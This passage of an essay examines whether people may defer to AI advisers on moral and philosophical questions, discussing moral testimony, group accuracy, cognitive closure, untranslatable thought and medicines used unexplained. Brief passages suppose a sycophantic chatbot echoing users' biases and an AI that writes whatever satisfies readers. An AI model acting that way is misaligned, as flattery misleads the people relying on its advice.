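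This limits how much Sliwa's defence helps supporters of AI-written philosophy, since almost every interesting philosophical answer is controversial. An AI that only added its opinion to the experts' would not help much. A useful AI adviser would have to be more like a chemical test with a good record on paintings of known origin, which would help the painting's owner more than another expert's opinion would.

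Sliwa thinks it strange to worry whether the man on the shore earns full moral credit. A weak swimmer who shouts for someone else to jump in may get less credit than the person who jumps, but what matters is getting the drowning child out of the water.

Hills concedes that Sliwa has explained some of the oddity, though perhaps not all of it. In *Moral Deference*, published as *A defense of moral deference* (2014), David Enoch offers an explanation of the rest. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to an expert who is more likely than they are to be right lowers that risk, so it is sometimes admirable and even morally required.

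Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference and connects this with the emotions behind moral judgements. Roughly, we want people to care about the particular things that are good or bad, such as an animal's pain, and not only about avoiding whatever happens to be wrong. A crew member who stuns fish only because an expert called it a duty may not care about their pain. Enoch thinks people feel the same unease about any opaque evidence on a moral question. If he is right, relying on Keren's imaginary brain scan to learn that eating meat is wrong would be just as disturbing as taking a friend's word for it.

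*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, grants that testimony gives people at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that they would understand more by ignoring it. That seems right, because Eleanor can accept the answer and look for the reasons later, with a better idea of where to look. But she might lose interest once she has the answer.

### Counting the mistakes

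A numerical example makes Enoch's duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing easier to assess. Suppose a person faces 100 moral decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. The person would choose rightly 60 times alone, while an adviser would choose rightly 90 times. Always deferring to the adviser cuts the person's mistakes from 40 to 10. If each mistake would have harmed somebody, 30 fewer people are harmed, whether or not the person deferring understands the advice.

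The adviser may be worse than it seems, though. Suppose there is a probability q that it is systematically bad and would be right only 30 times in 100. The expected number of right decisions under deference is then

90(1 − q) + 30q = 90 − 60q.

At q = 0.1 this comes to 84, and at q = 0.4 it is still 66. It falls to 60, the number the person could manage alone, when q reaches one half. A person who defers therefore does better on average even if they think the adviser is only slightly more likely than not to be good. They can accept this much doubt because a bad adviser would add thirty mistakes, the same number a good one would prevent.

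The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. This may understate the harm done by an adviser with bad values, which might well make its worst mistakes where the stakes are highest. If each of the bad adviser's mistakes did twice the usual harm, the break-even value of q would drop from 50% to about 23%.

A person can also avoid much of the risk by deferring selectively. Imagine that Peter has to judge 100 remarks, half of them blatant and half subtle. He judges 45 of the blatant ones correctly but only 15 of the subtle ones, which again makes 60. If he asks a good adviser about the subtle remarks alone, and the adviser is equally accurate about both kinds, he will judge 90 correctly, as many as if he had deferred on everything. If the adviser is bad, he will still get 15 of the subtle remarks right on average, for a total of 60, the same as if he had relied on his own judgment.

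Peter can do this without understanding the answers he receives, but only if he knows which judgements he is bad at. By comparing the adviser's answers with his own, he would learn only slowly which kind of adviser he had. A person who is right on 60 questions in 100, and whose mistakes are independent of the adviser's, would agree with the good adviser on about 58 and with the bad one on about 46.

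### Moral advice from a machine

Howell named his paper *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) after an imaginary app that answers moral questions correctly. With such an app, q would be zero. Howell suggests that people who could not otherwise learn a moral fact without great sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer rather than risk doing something impermissible. He thinks it might still have been better to acquire the same knowledge without deferring. Both points can be true, but the second matters mainly to the user, because the people the user would otherwise have wronged are equally protected either way.

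Real chatbots are less helpful to the argument. Sliwa recommends asking a friend partly because the friend doesn't share one's bias. The couple planning the wedding would probably describe their situation to the chatbot in a way that favoured asking for the money. A chatbot that tended to agree with its users would then repeat their bias as if it were an outsider's opinion. A less agreeable one might be a very good adviser in this case, since it has nothing to gain from the wedding.

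Sarah McGrath doubts that people can identify moral experts, because they can't check anyone's moral judgement without using their own. Sliwa replies that they can't independently check their own judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer it to someone else's. People can also notice that someone has judged well before, or gives reasonable answers to related questions. Her reply works better for friends than for machines. A friend who is sensible about weddings and bullying is probably sensible about other things, because a person's judgements on different subjects tend to be related in familiar ways. An AI might answer every familiar question well and still have very strange views about an unfamiliar one, and people would most want its help with unfamiliar questions.

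People can also use machines as a new way to avoid responsibility, much as Sliwa's character did by consulting her mother. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, tentatively proposes that anyone who receives false moral testimony also has evidence against it, which stops the testimony from justifying their false belief. Suppose an AI wrongly tells an official that it is fine to let fish suffocate. If Harman is right, the official cannot claim the belief was justified, and the sight of the fish thrashing on deck might be part of the contrary evidence. But such evidence is harder to imagine for subtle questions, like how to weigh one large harm against many small ones.

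A single AI may advise millions of people, far more than a bad friend could mislead. In the calculation above, the average number of mistakes per person is the same in both cases. But if everyone uses the same bad adviser, they will all make the same mistakes at once, and nobody will be left who acts differently and can serve as a comparison.

### Testimony outside ethics

Suppose a philosopher who studies knowledge says that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Can a listener come to know this by taking the philosopher's word for it? In *The Puzzle of Philosophical Testimony*, Ranalli (2020) points out that doing so seems intellectually wrong, although it is hard to see why philosophy should differ so much from other fields. He argues that philosophers have no adequate case for ruling it out. He also considers norms within philosophy that might forbid such beliefs, and concludes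 that the proposed norms are either implausible, compatible with believing on testimony, or mere rules of the discipline without much force.

Philosophers may have good professional reasons to work things out for themselves that don't apply to a judge who needs to know whether an addict acted freely. A rule of the discipline that requires this might resemble a ban on calculators in a mathematics exam, which makes sense for the candidates but which a shopkeeper adding up a bill can ignore.

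Allen (2019) argues in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?* that we should not, and suggests that this may be because philosophy does not aim at truth. Allen also distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about testimony in ethics and aesthetics. Testimony might be unable to give people knowledge of these matters, or it might give them knowledge that some further norm forbids them to use. The difference would matter a great deal to the judge, because a rule against using knowledge would have to be very important to outweigh an unjust sentence.

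*The testimony challenge against the possibility of philosophical knowledge* defends the stronger claim that philosophical testimony cannot justify philosophical beliefs at all. This claim is easier to accept about a lone philosopher on a disputed question than about a source with a long record of being right. If a machine had answered a thousand philosophical questions correctly, that record would be ordinary evidence and would justify some confidence in its next answer. As with Keren's brain scan, the difficulty is getting such a record.

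Lewis Ross takes a more moderate position. According to LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), he worries that philosophers divide their work into tiny specialised questions, as scientists do, but then refuse to rely on one another's findings. He proposes that progress may occur within small research communities, which would let philosophers reject extreme pessimism about deference. It seems easier to accept an answer from someone who shares one's starting points. For example, an authority that already thinks animal pain matters can take an expert's word on how to compare a brief severe pain with a long mild one, but one that doubts whether animal pain matters at all must first settle that question, and the expert may have assumed the answer.

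Many philosophical answers outside ethics have no obvious practical use. Hardly anyone would behave differently on learning that knowledge is more than justified true belief, so a person who accepts this without understanding it benefits very little. The same is true of many facts in astronomy. Other theoretical answers could be extremely useful. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, mentions the disputed question of whether a person would survive if artificial duplicates replaced all of their brain cells. Anyone considering the operation would badly want the right answer and would probably accept it without an explanation.

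### Acting on one view and arguing for another

Barnett assumes that philosophers cannot rationally believe most of their controversial views, because so many equally capable philosophers disagree. They therefore seem forced to be either irrational or insincere. He suggests that they distinguish their overall opinion from the view that seems right to them when they set aside other philosophers' agreement and disagreement. Similarly, jurors told to ignore a piece of evidence can say what the rest supports, even though they can't forget what they saw. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Jackson instead proposes that philosophers may believe their theories while giving them only a middling to low probability.

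In one of Barnett's examples, 45 of 50 doctors think that drug X is the better treatment for an illness, and the other five, including Holly, favour drug Y. In past disputes the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should therefore give her patients X. She may still have good reason to study Y, because the doctors will learn more if they don't all investigate the same drug, and people often do their best research on the option that seems right to them. Similarly, a governor should veto a policy that most experts think harmful, even if the governor likes it, but the same person should argue for it as a member of an expert committee.

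Something like this could work with an AI adviser. Officials could follow its answer about fish while philosophers who disagreed kept publishing objections, which might eventually show that the answer was wrong.

Barnett also shows that deference can make a group less accurate. Five people have to choose between two answers to a logic problem by majority vote. One of them, Vi, is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If everybody copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote for their own answers, it needs at least three correct votes. When Vi is right, at least two of the other four must also be right, and the chance of this is about 95%. When Vi is wrong, at least three of them must be right, and the chance is about 74%. Altogether the team succeeds about 93% of the time:

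0.9 × 0.949 + 0.1 × 0.738 ≈ 0.928.

So a player who disagrees with Vi may do best to vote for their own answer, even though it is probably wrong. If the player answers p and Vi answers not-p, p has only a one in four chance of being correct. Voting for p is still useful because it preserves information that the other players would lose by copying.

If the other four players stay the same, voting independently beats copying Vi, the expert, only while Vi is right less than about 94% of the time. If Vi were right 99% of the time, voting independently would lower the team's accuracy from 99% to about 95%.

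Independence can be worth far more in larger groups. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time, which makes the group more accurate than an adviser who is right 90% of the time. Each person would make better private decisions by deferring to that adviser, but if they all deferred when they voted, the group's accuracy would fall to 90%. In practice people's moral mistakes are far from independent, since neighbours often have similar upbringings and read the same newspaper, so a real majority would do much worse than 98%. Still, people who want to rely on AI for their own choices have some reason to form a separate opinion before a public vote.

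### People who never met the argument

Philosophical work can also help people who have never heard its conclusion. In the nineteenth century George Boole showed how to treat parts of logic as a kind of algebra. Claude Shannon learned about Boole's logic in a philosophy class, and in the 1930s he realised that it also described electrical switches. Two switches in a row work like "and", because current flows only if both are closed, while two switches side by side work like "or", because current flows if either is closed. Around the same time Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer while answering the question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide what follows logically from what. Billions of people now use computers without having heard of this work.

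This work began partly with philosophical questions about reasoning, though some would count it as mathematics. The users didn't need to understand it, but Shannon did, because he had to see that laws about statements would also hold for switches. Seeing this took a non-moral version of Hills's fourth ability. If a machine had given him Boole's laws with a guarantee but no explanation, he might still have noticed the resemblance, because it lies in the laws and not in their proofs. Once he had shown how to build the circuits, engineers could follow his methods with much less insight.

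Theories of rights have affected law, though their effects are harder to measure. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people have natural rights which governments must protect, and the American Declaration of Independence used similar language in 1776. War and taxes also helped shape the law. A defendant who goes free because the police had no warrant benefits from a legal right without knowing any political theory, and the officers who obtain a warrant next time needn't know any either. But a judge who has to apply an old rule about papers and houses to a mobile phone must think about what the rule is for.

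The Declaration also shows that people may do little with a principle they claim to accept. Many of its signers owned slaves while declaring that all men are created equal. They could have applied the principle to the people they owned, and their failure to do so probably owed more to self-interest than to any difficulty in following the argument. A clearer explanation probably would not have changed many of their minds, but a law they had to obey would have helped the slaves at once.

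Philosophical work on animals has also affected the law. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, which then covered these animals in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022. The Act mainly makes ministers answer for how their policies affect animals and does not ban boiling crabs alive, so its benefit to any given crab is uncertain. If it leads to such a ban, crabs will benefit because ministers and members of parliament accepted a conclusion that few of them could have defended in detail.

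Birch's team did understand the conclusion. They had to decide what would count as evidence of suffering in an animal so unlike a human, and then judge whether the studies provided it. If a reliable AI had reached the same conclusion on grounds people couldn't understand, Parliament could have passed the same Act, but ministers would have been as stuck over insects as the fishing officials were over shrimp. They would also have struggled to judge whether a later study undermined the conclusion.

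Even then, the ministers would have needed to understand the conclusion, though not the reasons for it. They had to know what it meant for a crab to suffer, and roughly what would prevent it, before they could turn the conclusion into law. An AI could do part of this work by drafting the rule itself. A fishing crew can follow an instruction to stun each crab at a certain voltage even if nobody on board or in the ministry knows its purpose.

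## Philosophy that no human could understand

The ministers could have followed the reasons for protecting crabs if they had spent a few years studying zoology. But some philosophical questions might have answers that depend on ideas no human mind can form, so study would not help. Officials would then have no human expert to consult, and might get nothing usable except instructions, such as the right voltage for a crab.

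### Ordinary answers that people cannot think

In *Problems in Philosophy*, Colin McGinn (1993) suggested that people already face several old questions whose answers they cannot understand, including how the brain produces consciousness and how anyone can act freely. He thinks these questions are meaningful and their answers are ordinary facts about nature, but that we make little progress towards them because our minds are not suited to the task, much as our bodies are not suited to flying.

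McGinn describes a mind as cognitively closed to a problem when, by its nature, it cannot form the concepts needed to solve it. He calls a question a problem for a creature that could in principle answer it, and a mystery for one that could not. The same question, whatever its subject, can therefore be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. Steam engines would be no more magical if nobody were clever enough to understand them.

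He imagines intelligent beings who cannot form the idea of a gap inside an object. They understand the gap between one stone and the next, but can only think of each stone as solid all the way through. They wonder how it is possible to cut a stone in two or squeeze it into a smaller space. Suppose the answer is that objects are made of small parts with empty space between them. We would easily understand this, but to them the question would seem as deep as the question of consciousness seems to us.

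McGinn also guesses at why humans struggle with philosophy. People understand a subject best when they can divide it into simple elements and find the laws by which the elements combine, a way of thinking he calls CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". It suits physics, geometry and the grammar that lets us form endless new sentences from a limited stock of words. But nobody can see how nerve cells combine to make a feeling in the way that bricks combine to make a wall. So philosophers keep moving between four positions: they reduce the puzzling thing to something ordinary, accept it as a brute fact, appeal to something supernatural, or deny that it exists.

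A species with different talents might find these questions as easy as elementary geometry and struggle with simple mechanics. An AI might have such talents, since McGinn describes human reasoning as slow, limited to about one thing at a time, and dependent on the senses, and a computer need not have these weaknesses. But language models learn mostly from human writing, and McGinn would probably not take their success in mathematics as strong evidence of such talents, since he counts mathematics among the subjects that suit CALM thinking. He also holds, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, that every cognitive organism has limits on what it can understand, so an AI would probably have limits too, though perhaps different ones.

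The main evidence for McGinn's view is philosophy's lack of progress, but this has other possible explanations. Chalmers, for example, points out that philosophers can easily deny each other's premises. McGinn admits that no single experiment could settle the matter and asks readers only to take the hypothesis seriously. He also argues from a picture of the mind as a set of specialised tools, like a Swiss army knife, but Pérez finds these arguments inconclusive. McGinn says that people can sometimes use a tool for a job it was not made for. Having the wrong mental tools might therefore make philosophy very slow without making it impossible.

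Even if McGinn's hypothesis is right, it creates only a limited problem for a fishing authority. It concerns how consciousness is possible, and the authority mainly needs to know whether fish are conscious. McGinn largely excludes ethics and politics from his hypothesis, so the authority could still argue in the ordinary way about how much the fish's pain matters.

One of McGinn's odder suggestions is that our genes may already contain the solution to the mind-body problem. He infers that they encode the principles involved because they guide the building of a conscious brain whenever a child develops. If so, every conscious person benefits from a philosophical solution that nobody understands. But a baker can make bread from a recipe that doesn't explain why dough rises. McGinn considers a similar objection, that genes may specify only proteins. He replies that it is more natural to say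 they specify what the proteins make, just as we say that a beaver represents a dam and not just a heap of sticks. Even on that description, genes seem to contain a plan for making consciousness but no explanation of why the plan works.

### Whether anyone could recognise it as philosophy

Thomas Nagel claims more generally that there may be facts no human could conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs Nagel's argument from the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people keep the mental age of a nine-year-old all their lives and will never grasp some truths that others can. There could be beings as far above the rest of us as we are above these people, and those beings might conceive things that we cannot. Nagel thinks it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what humans can think about.

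A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books drew a comparison with a dog that cannot understand calculus. But calculus does not puzzle a dog, whereas McGinn's beings can state the question they cannot answer. If an AI answers a question that people have asked, they at least know what the answer is about. An answer to a question that no human could ask would be much harder to use, or even to recognise as an answer.

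If a machine printed a million symbols and nobody could interpret any of them, it is unclear why we should call them thoughts. Donald Davidson (1973) raised this difficulty about recognition in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He argues that we can't work out what someone's words mean without knowing a good deal about what they believe, and can't attribute detailed beliefs to them without interpreting their words. We can start only by assuming that the speaker agrees with us about most things. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", we conclude that the friend uses the word differently. We can tell only because so much else the friend says makes sense.

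Someone might reply that the symbols express truths in a language that humans cannot translate. Davidson doubts that we understand this reply. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory must imply a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The part after "if and only if" translates the German sentence into English. Without a translation nobody can complete the statement, and Davidson thinks we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. An interpreter would not help. If a Saturnian offered to translate for a Plutonian whom nobody else understood, we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnian was translating, and whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

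Nagel treats this as a form of idealism, because it seems to make reality depend on what we can think. Edward objects that Nagel never answers the argument from Tarski and mostly explains why the opposite view is intuitive. That objection seems fair. But Davidson's argument looks much stronger as an account of what we could have reason to believe than of what could exist, since a being might have thoughts that nobody would ever have grounds to attribute to it.

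The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, invented a machine that illustrates the difference. The American military builds a supercomputer nicknamed Honest Annie, which receives nine months of education and then stops responding to anything. Perhaps it is thinking about matters far beyond its builders' understanding, but it would look the same if it had broken, and some officials suspect sabotage. Nobody would have any reason to rely on it.

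By contrast, people can interpret nearly everything a chatbot writes. It can discuss train times and tax law, and users can check whether its programs run. Davidson accepts that we can make sense of a local failure of translation when the rest goes well. So his argument would not rule out a chatbot writing an obscure treatise and describing it in English as a theory of free will. Unlike the Saturnian, the chatbot would have given us a huge number of chances to test our understanding of its English. We would still have to ask whether its description of the treatise was true.

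People might get some evidence of whether a treatise they cannot understand is useful by comparing an AI's predictions with and without it. Suppose an AI predicts which unresponsive hospital patients will later report having been awake. It is correct for 90 patients in 100 when it can use its own obscure treatise on consciousness, and for about 60 when it cannot. The treatise must then contain something useful, but that could be a clever summary of brain measurements rather than a theory of consciousness. A treatise on free will would be harder to test, because there would be no later reports to check the predictions against.

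Philosophy could also be beyond human understanding even if people knew every word in it. Edward gives the example of a child who can play chess and sees a player resign. The child is told that the other player could force checkmate in four moves, but cannot understand how, even when both players demonstrate it on the board. The child already has every concept needed for the explanation. If the losing player had thirty legal replies each time, a full explanation would have to cover 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play. Forced mates usually involve far fewer lines, but still too many for this child to keep in mind at once.

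An AI could similarly write an argument in plain English that no human could take in as a whole. Edward uses the example to defend Davidson, who can say that our language can express every truth while admitting that we would fail to understand some of them. This case is also more hopeful than McGinn's, because people who can follow each line can divide the lines among themselves or have a program check them. Adding more people who cannot conceive of a gap inside a stone would not help.

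### Simplified accounts

The chess players could tell the child that the king is trapped because the rook covers its only way out. This leaves out nearly everything but still gives a reason. The child can see that moving the rook would let the king escape, and look for a similar trap in another game. If the players instead say that the winning side's pieces work well together, the child may feel better about the resignation without learning why it happened.

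A simplified argument conveys reasons if listeners can use it to work out correctly something they haven't been told. Suppose an AI gives a short version of its argument that people can deserve blame. Readers could try to predict its verdicts on an addict and a man acting under hypnosis, and say which fact about each person made the difference. They could also read an equally fluent short version of an argument that the AI considers bad. If they found both versions equally illuminating, the first probably only reassured them. Experiments on teaching people what machines have learned use similar tests in subjects where people have right answers to compare theirs with.

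Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, warned that philosophers share the human weakness for explaining what we can't comprehend in terms that suit something familiar but entirely different. He had in mind people who model the relation between mind and brain on some past success in science. An AI that produced more of whatever satisfied its readers would be very good at finding such comparisons.

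It would also be hard to check whether a simplified version was accurate. When a physicist writes a popular book, other physicists can point out where it misleads. If no human can follow an argument, only another AI could compare the simplified version with the original. People could still evaluate the simplified version as an argument in its own right, and it might be a good one even if it misrepresented the original.

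McGinn expects that where closure is complete, simplification would fail altogether, and we would not understand the solutions of more gifted beings however patiently they explained them. Lem's machine Golem XIV meets a similar difficulty after it loses interest in military strategy and lectures to humans about their place in the universe. According to *To Hear the Other*, Golem adapts its speech to its audience, but the lecture halls gradually empty and it finds that it cannot make its inhuman thought comprehensible.

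Complete failure may be rarer than this suggests. Somebody could tell McGinn's beings that a stone is like a crowd, whose members can move closer together until they touch. They understand crowds, so they could infer that a stone will shrink only up to a point. They would have to take the comparison figuratively, because they could not conceive of anything inside a stone like the spaces between people.

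### Using a structure one cannot picture

The same beings could go further with a little algebra. Suppose a fraction *e* of an object's volume *V* is empty and its solid parts cannot shrink. The smallest volume it can reach is then

(1 − *e*)*V*.

If *e* is 0.4, a ten-litre block will shrink to six litres and no further. The beings could find *e* by squeezing a small sample, treat it as an unexplained property of the material, and predict the behaviour of much larger blocks. They could also say what would happen if *e* were 0.2. Although they could not explain what *e* was, they could apply the theory to new cases and work out how changing one thing would affect another, which is a large part of understanding why something happens.

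*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) draws a similar distinction in reply to McGinn. It argues that we might be able to represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it psychologically, and that McGinn gets from being unable to grasp an answer to being unable to represent it by using "understanding" in two senses. Physics offers some support. In a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024), Nagel observes that scientists have learned to think about the physical world without thinking of how it looks, feels or sounds. A rational being with none of our senses could share their understanding by following the mathematics. This may work less well for consciousness, where how things feel is what needs explaining.

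People might learn from an opaque philosophical theory which facts its conclusions depend on. An AI's theory of responsibility could come with a table of its verdicts on 10,000 imaginary offenders. A judge might notice that the verdicts vary with an offender's ability to respond to reasons and hardly at all with whether the offender could have done otherwise. Philosophers could then look for arguments that responsibility depends on the first and hardly at all on the second. Kepler similarly found his laws of planetary motion by studying Tycho Brahe's tables, but he could check the laws against the planets. The judge could check the pattern only against more of the AI's verdicts, which would confirm what the theory implies but not that it is right.

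### Changing the human mind

If the obstacle is the human mind, people could try to change it. McGinn mentions intellectual "prostheses" and brain enhancement as possible routes to philosophical truth, but he is not sure we should want them, because a mind that solved philosophical problems easily might lack whatever makes human art and personal relationships what they are.

In *Lem at Amazon*, Lem explains that his Golem regards the whole of human emotional life as redundant, a view Lem himself rejects. If someone wanted to understand free will because they were anxious about their own choices, giving up their emotions to do so would make little sense, since they might get the answer and no longer care about it.

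A milder change would be to learn new concepts. Nagel (1998) describes his position on mind and body as close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He thinks our failure to see how the two are related is a sign that our present concepts are inadequate, and he hopes we will develop better ones. With the right concepts, we might look at a brain and see it as tasting chocolate, which is inconceivable now. Someone who had never studied mathematics might find a ten-dimensional space inconceivable too, and a course in linear algebra would change their mind without making them a different kind of creature.

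More drastic changes raise the question of who benefits. Edward points out that a person whose abilities improved enough would no longer count as one of "us" in Nagel's sense. But nine-year-olds also grow into adults who understand far more, and hardly anyone thinks the child loses out. That change is gradual, and the adult keeps many of the child's memories and friends. If someone's whole way of thinking were replaced overnight, it would be harder to regard the change as good for them.

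Enhancing some people so that they could understand such philosophy might also do little for everybody else. In Ted Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table* (*Nature*, 2000), a gene therapy produces "metahumans", who share their discoveries by sending them directly from brain to brain. The therapy works only if doctors give it before the embryo's brain starts to form, so adults cannot become metahumans. Parents who choose it must either watch their child become incomprehensible to them or cut the child off from metahuman culture, and almost all parents stop choosing it. An enhanced philosopher would have more in common with other people than a machine does, but might be no better at explaining the answer to them.

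### Interpreting what nobody can fully follow

Chiang's story takes the form of a journal editorial, set 25 years after the last report of original human research. Metahuman science has brought many benefits, and human scientists have turned to interpreting it. Some study cryptic translations of metahuman papers. Others take apart metahuman devices to learn the principles behind them, or try to work out from a distance what is happening in a giant particle collider under the Gobi Desert. Critics compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europeans.

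The editorial defends the work as a way of increasing human knowledge and suggests that humans may notice uses that metahumans would overlook, such as a therapy that would let adults gradually upgrade their minds. The interpreters in the story have a good precedent, because experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of old metahuman papers on genetics. But a philosopher who interpreted an AI's treatise on free will could not test the reading by experiment. Two interpreters might produce opposite readings, each consistent with every sentence that anyone could understand.

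Even a mistaken interpretation of an AI's treatise could be good philosophy, because it may contain an excellent argument. In 1982 Saul Kripke published an interpretation of Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Many scholars, McGinn among them, thought he had got Wittgenstein wrong, but philosophers have discussed Kripke's version ever since as a problem in its own right. Readers benefit from following Kripke's reasoning, whatever Wittgenstein meant. In the same way, an interpreter of an AI's treatise might publish an argument that people could understand and criticise, even if the AI had meant something else.

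The treatise would have to contribute something, though, or interpreters could do as well by studying something meaningless. If it held the answer, its interpreters should come up with good arguments more often than philosophers who had never seen it. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of interpreters the real treatise and the other half a scrambled version, then asking judges to rate the resulting arguments without knowing which version each interpreter had read. If the arguments from the scrambled version were just as good, people would have no reason to credit the AI with the philosophy, and the interpreters could reasonably claim it as their own.

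## Medicines and scientific results that work unexplained

Like those interpreters, doctors have often tried to explain medicines that came to them without an explanation, but in their case patients were already taking the medicines and getting better.

### Treatments older than their explanations

A chemist at Bayer made pure aspirin in 1897, and people took it for more than seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, chemicals that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. His explanation was incomplete, and researchers did not publish a detailed picture of what aspirin does to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins until 1995.

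General anaesthesia went unexplained for longer. The dentist William Morton put a patient to sleep with ether in front of an audience of doctors in Boston in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton separately found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose that works. This let chemists predict how strong a new anaesthetic would be. Many of them concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, but most researchers now think they act mainly on proteins. The predictions were good even though the membrane theory was probably wrong, and the drugs kept patients asleep during surgery regardless.

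Nobody is yet sure why lithium works. The psychiatrist John Cade tried it on guinea pigs while following a mistaken idea about uric acid, and in 1949 he reported that it calmed patients with mania. An effective dose is not far below a poisonous one, so doctors measure the lithium in a patient's blood. They learned the safe range by observing patients.

Ether and lithium are stronger examples than the usual one of a cure for cancer, which somebody in a laboratory presumably understands even if the patient doesn't. Patients who took ether or lithium had no expert to rely on who understood how the drugs worked. Such drugs are still sold today. The makers of modafinil, which keeps people awake, state on the leaflet that its mechanism is unknown.

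Aspirin cured headaches just as well before Vane's discovery, but the discovery explained why it can also make the stomach bleed, since prostaglandins help protect the stomach's lining. It also helped researchers see why a small daily dose prevents blood clots. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot replace the enzyme that aspirin disables, so one dose affects them for the rest of their lives, about ten days. Chemists used the explanation to design painkillers that would spare the stomach, but people still had to try them to find out whether they were safe. One of these, Vioxx, was easier on the stomach but raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004.

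### What a controlled trial replaces

For centuries doctors also bled patients with fevers, and they had an explanation for why this should help. Many of the patients recovered, as people with fevers often do, so a doctor's impression that a treatment works is weak evidence.

In a controlled trial, chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets a placebo or the usual care, so the two groups differ only randomly in everything else, including things nobody has thought of. If neither patients nor doctors know who is getting what, their hopes can't influence one group more than the other. Suppose 500 patients take a drug and 500 take a placebo, and 60 die in the first group and 100 in the second. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the drug acts, so people can know from the trial that the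 drug works, and act on that, without understanding why.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on this point in 2019 to defend medical AI systems whose workings nobody can interpret. Critics wanted such systems to justify their advice the way a human consultant would. London replied that this demand suits bridge-building, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate how much weight a design will bear, but not medicine, where theories are often less reliable than trials. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, even though researchers had reasons to expect each of them to work.

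A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, on the theory that this would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the others.

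London adds that doctors' judgement is often opaque. A doctor deciding whether a treatment suits an elderly patient with diabetes may be unable to explain the decision, and another equally good doctor may decide differently. So a hospital that rejects an accurate program because nobody can interpret it may be relying on doctors' judgement that is just as hard to interpret and less accurate. If 100 people have a disease, and an opaque program finds 95 of them while an interpretable one finds 88, choosing the interpretable one leaves seven more people undiagnosed.

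He says, however, that hospitals should use a program only for the task on which it has proved accurate, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. This approach depends almost entirely on being able to recognise a good result.

### A drug that AI found

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of three or four years after diagnosis. Researchers used AI to pick out the protein TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug.

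*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 ml among the 18 who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml among the 17 on the placebo.

That is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. These figures imply a difference between the groups of roughly 119 ml, with a range from around −10 to 250 ml, so it could just barely be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Depending on the dose, 72% to 83% of treated patients had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most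 common reasons for stopping treatment.

A larger trial is under way. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing the drug, announced the first dose in September. The trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients with psoriasis after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on a rival drug. American regulators are due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that people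 dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered.

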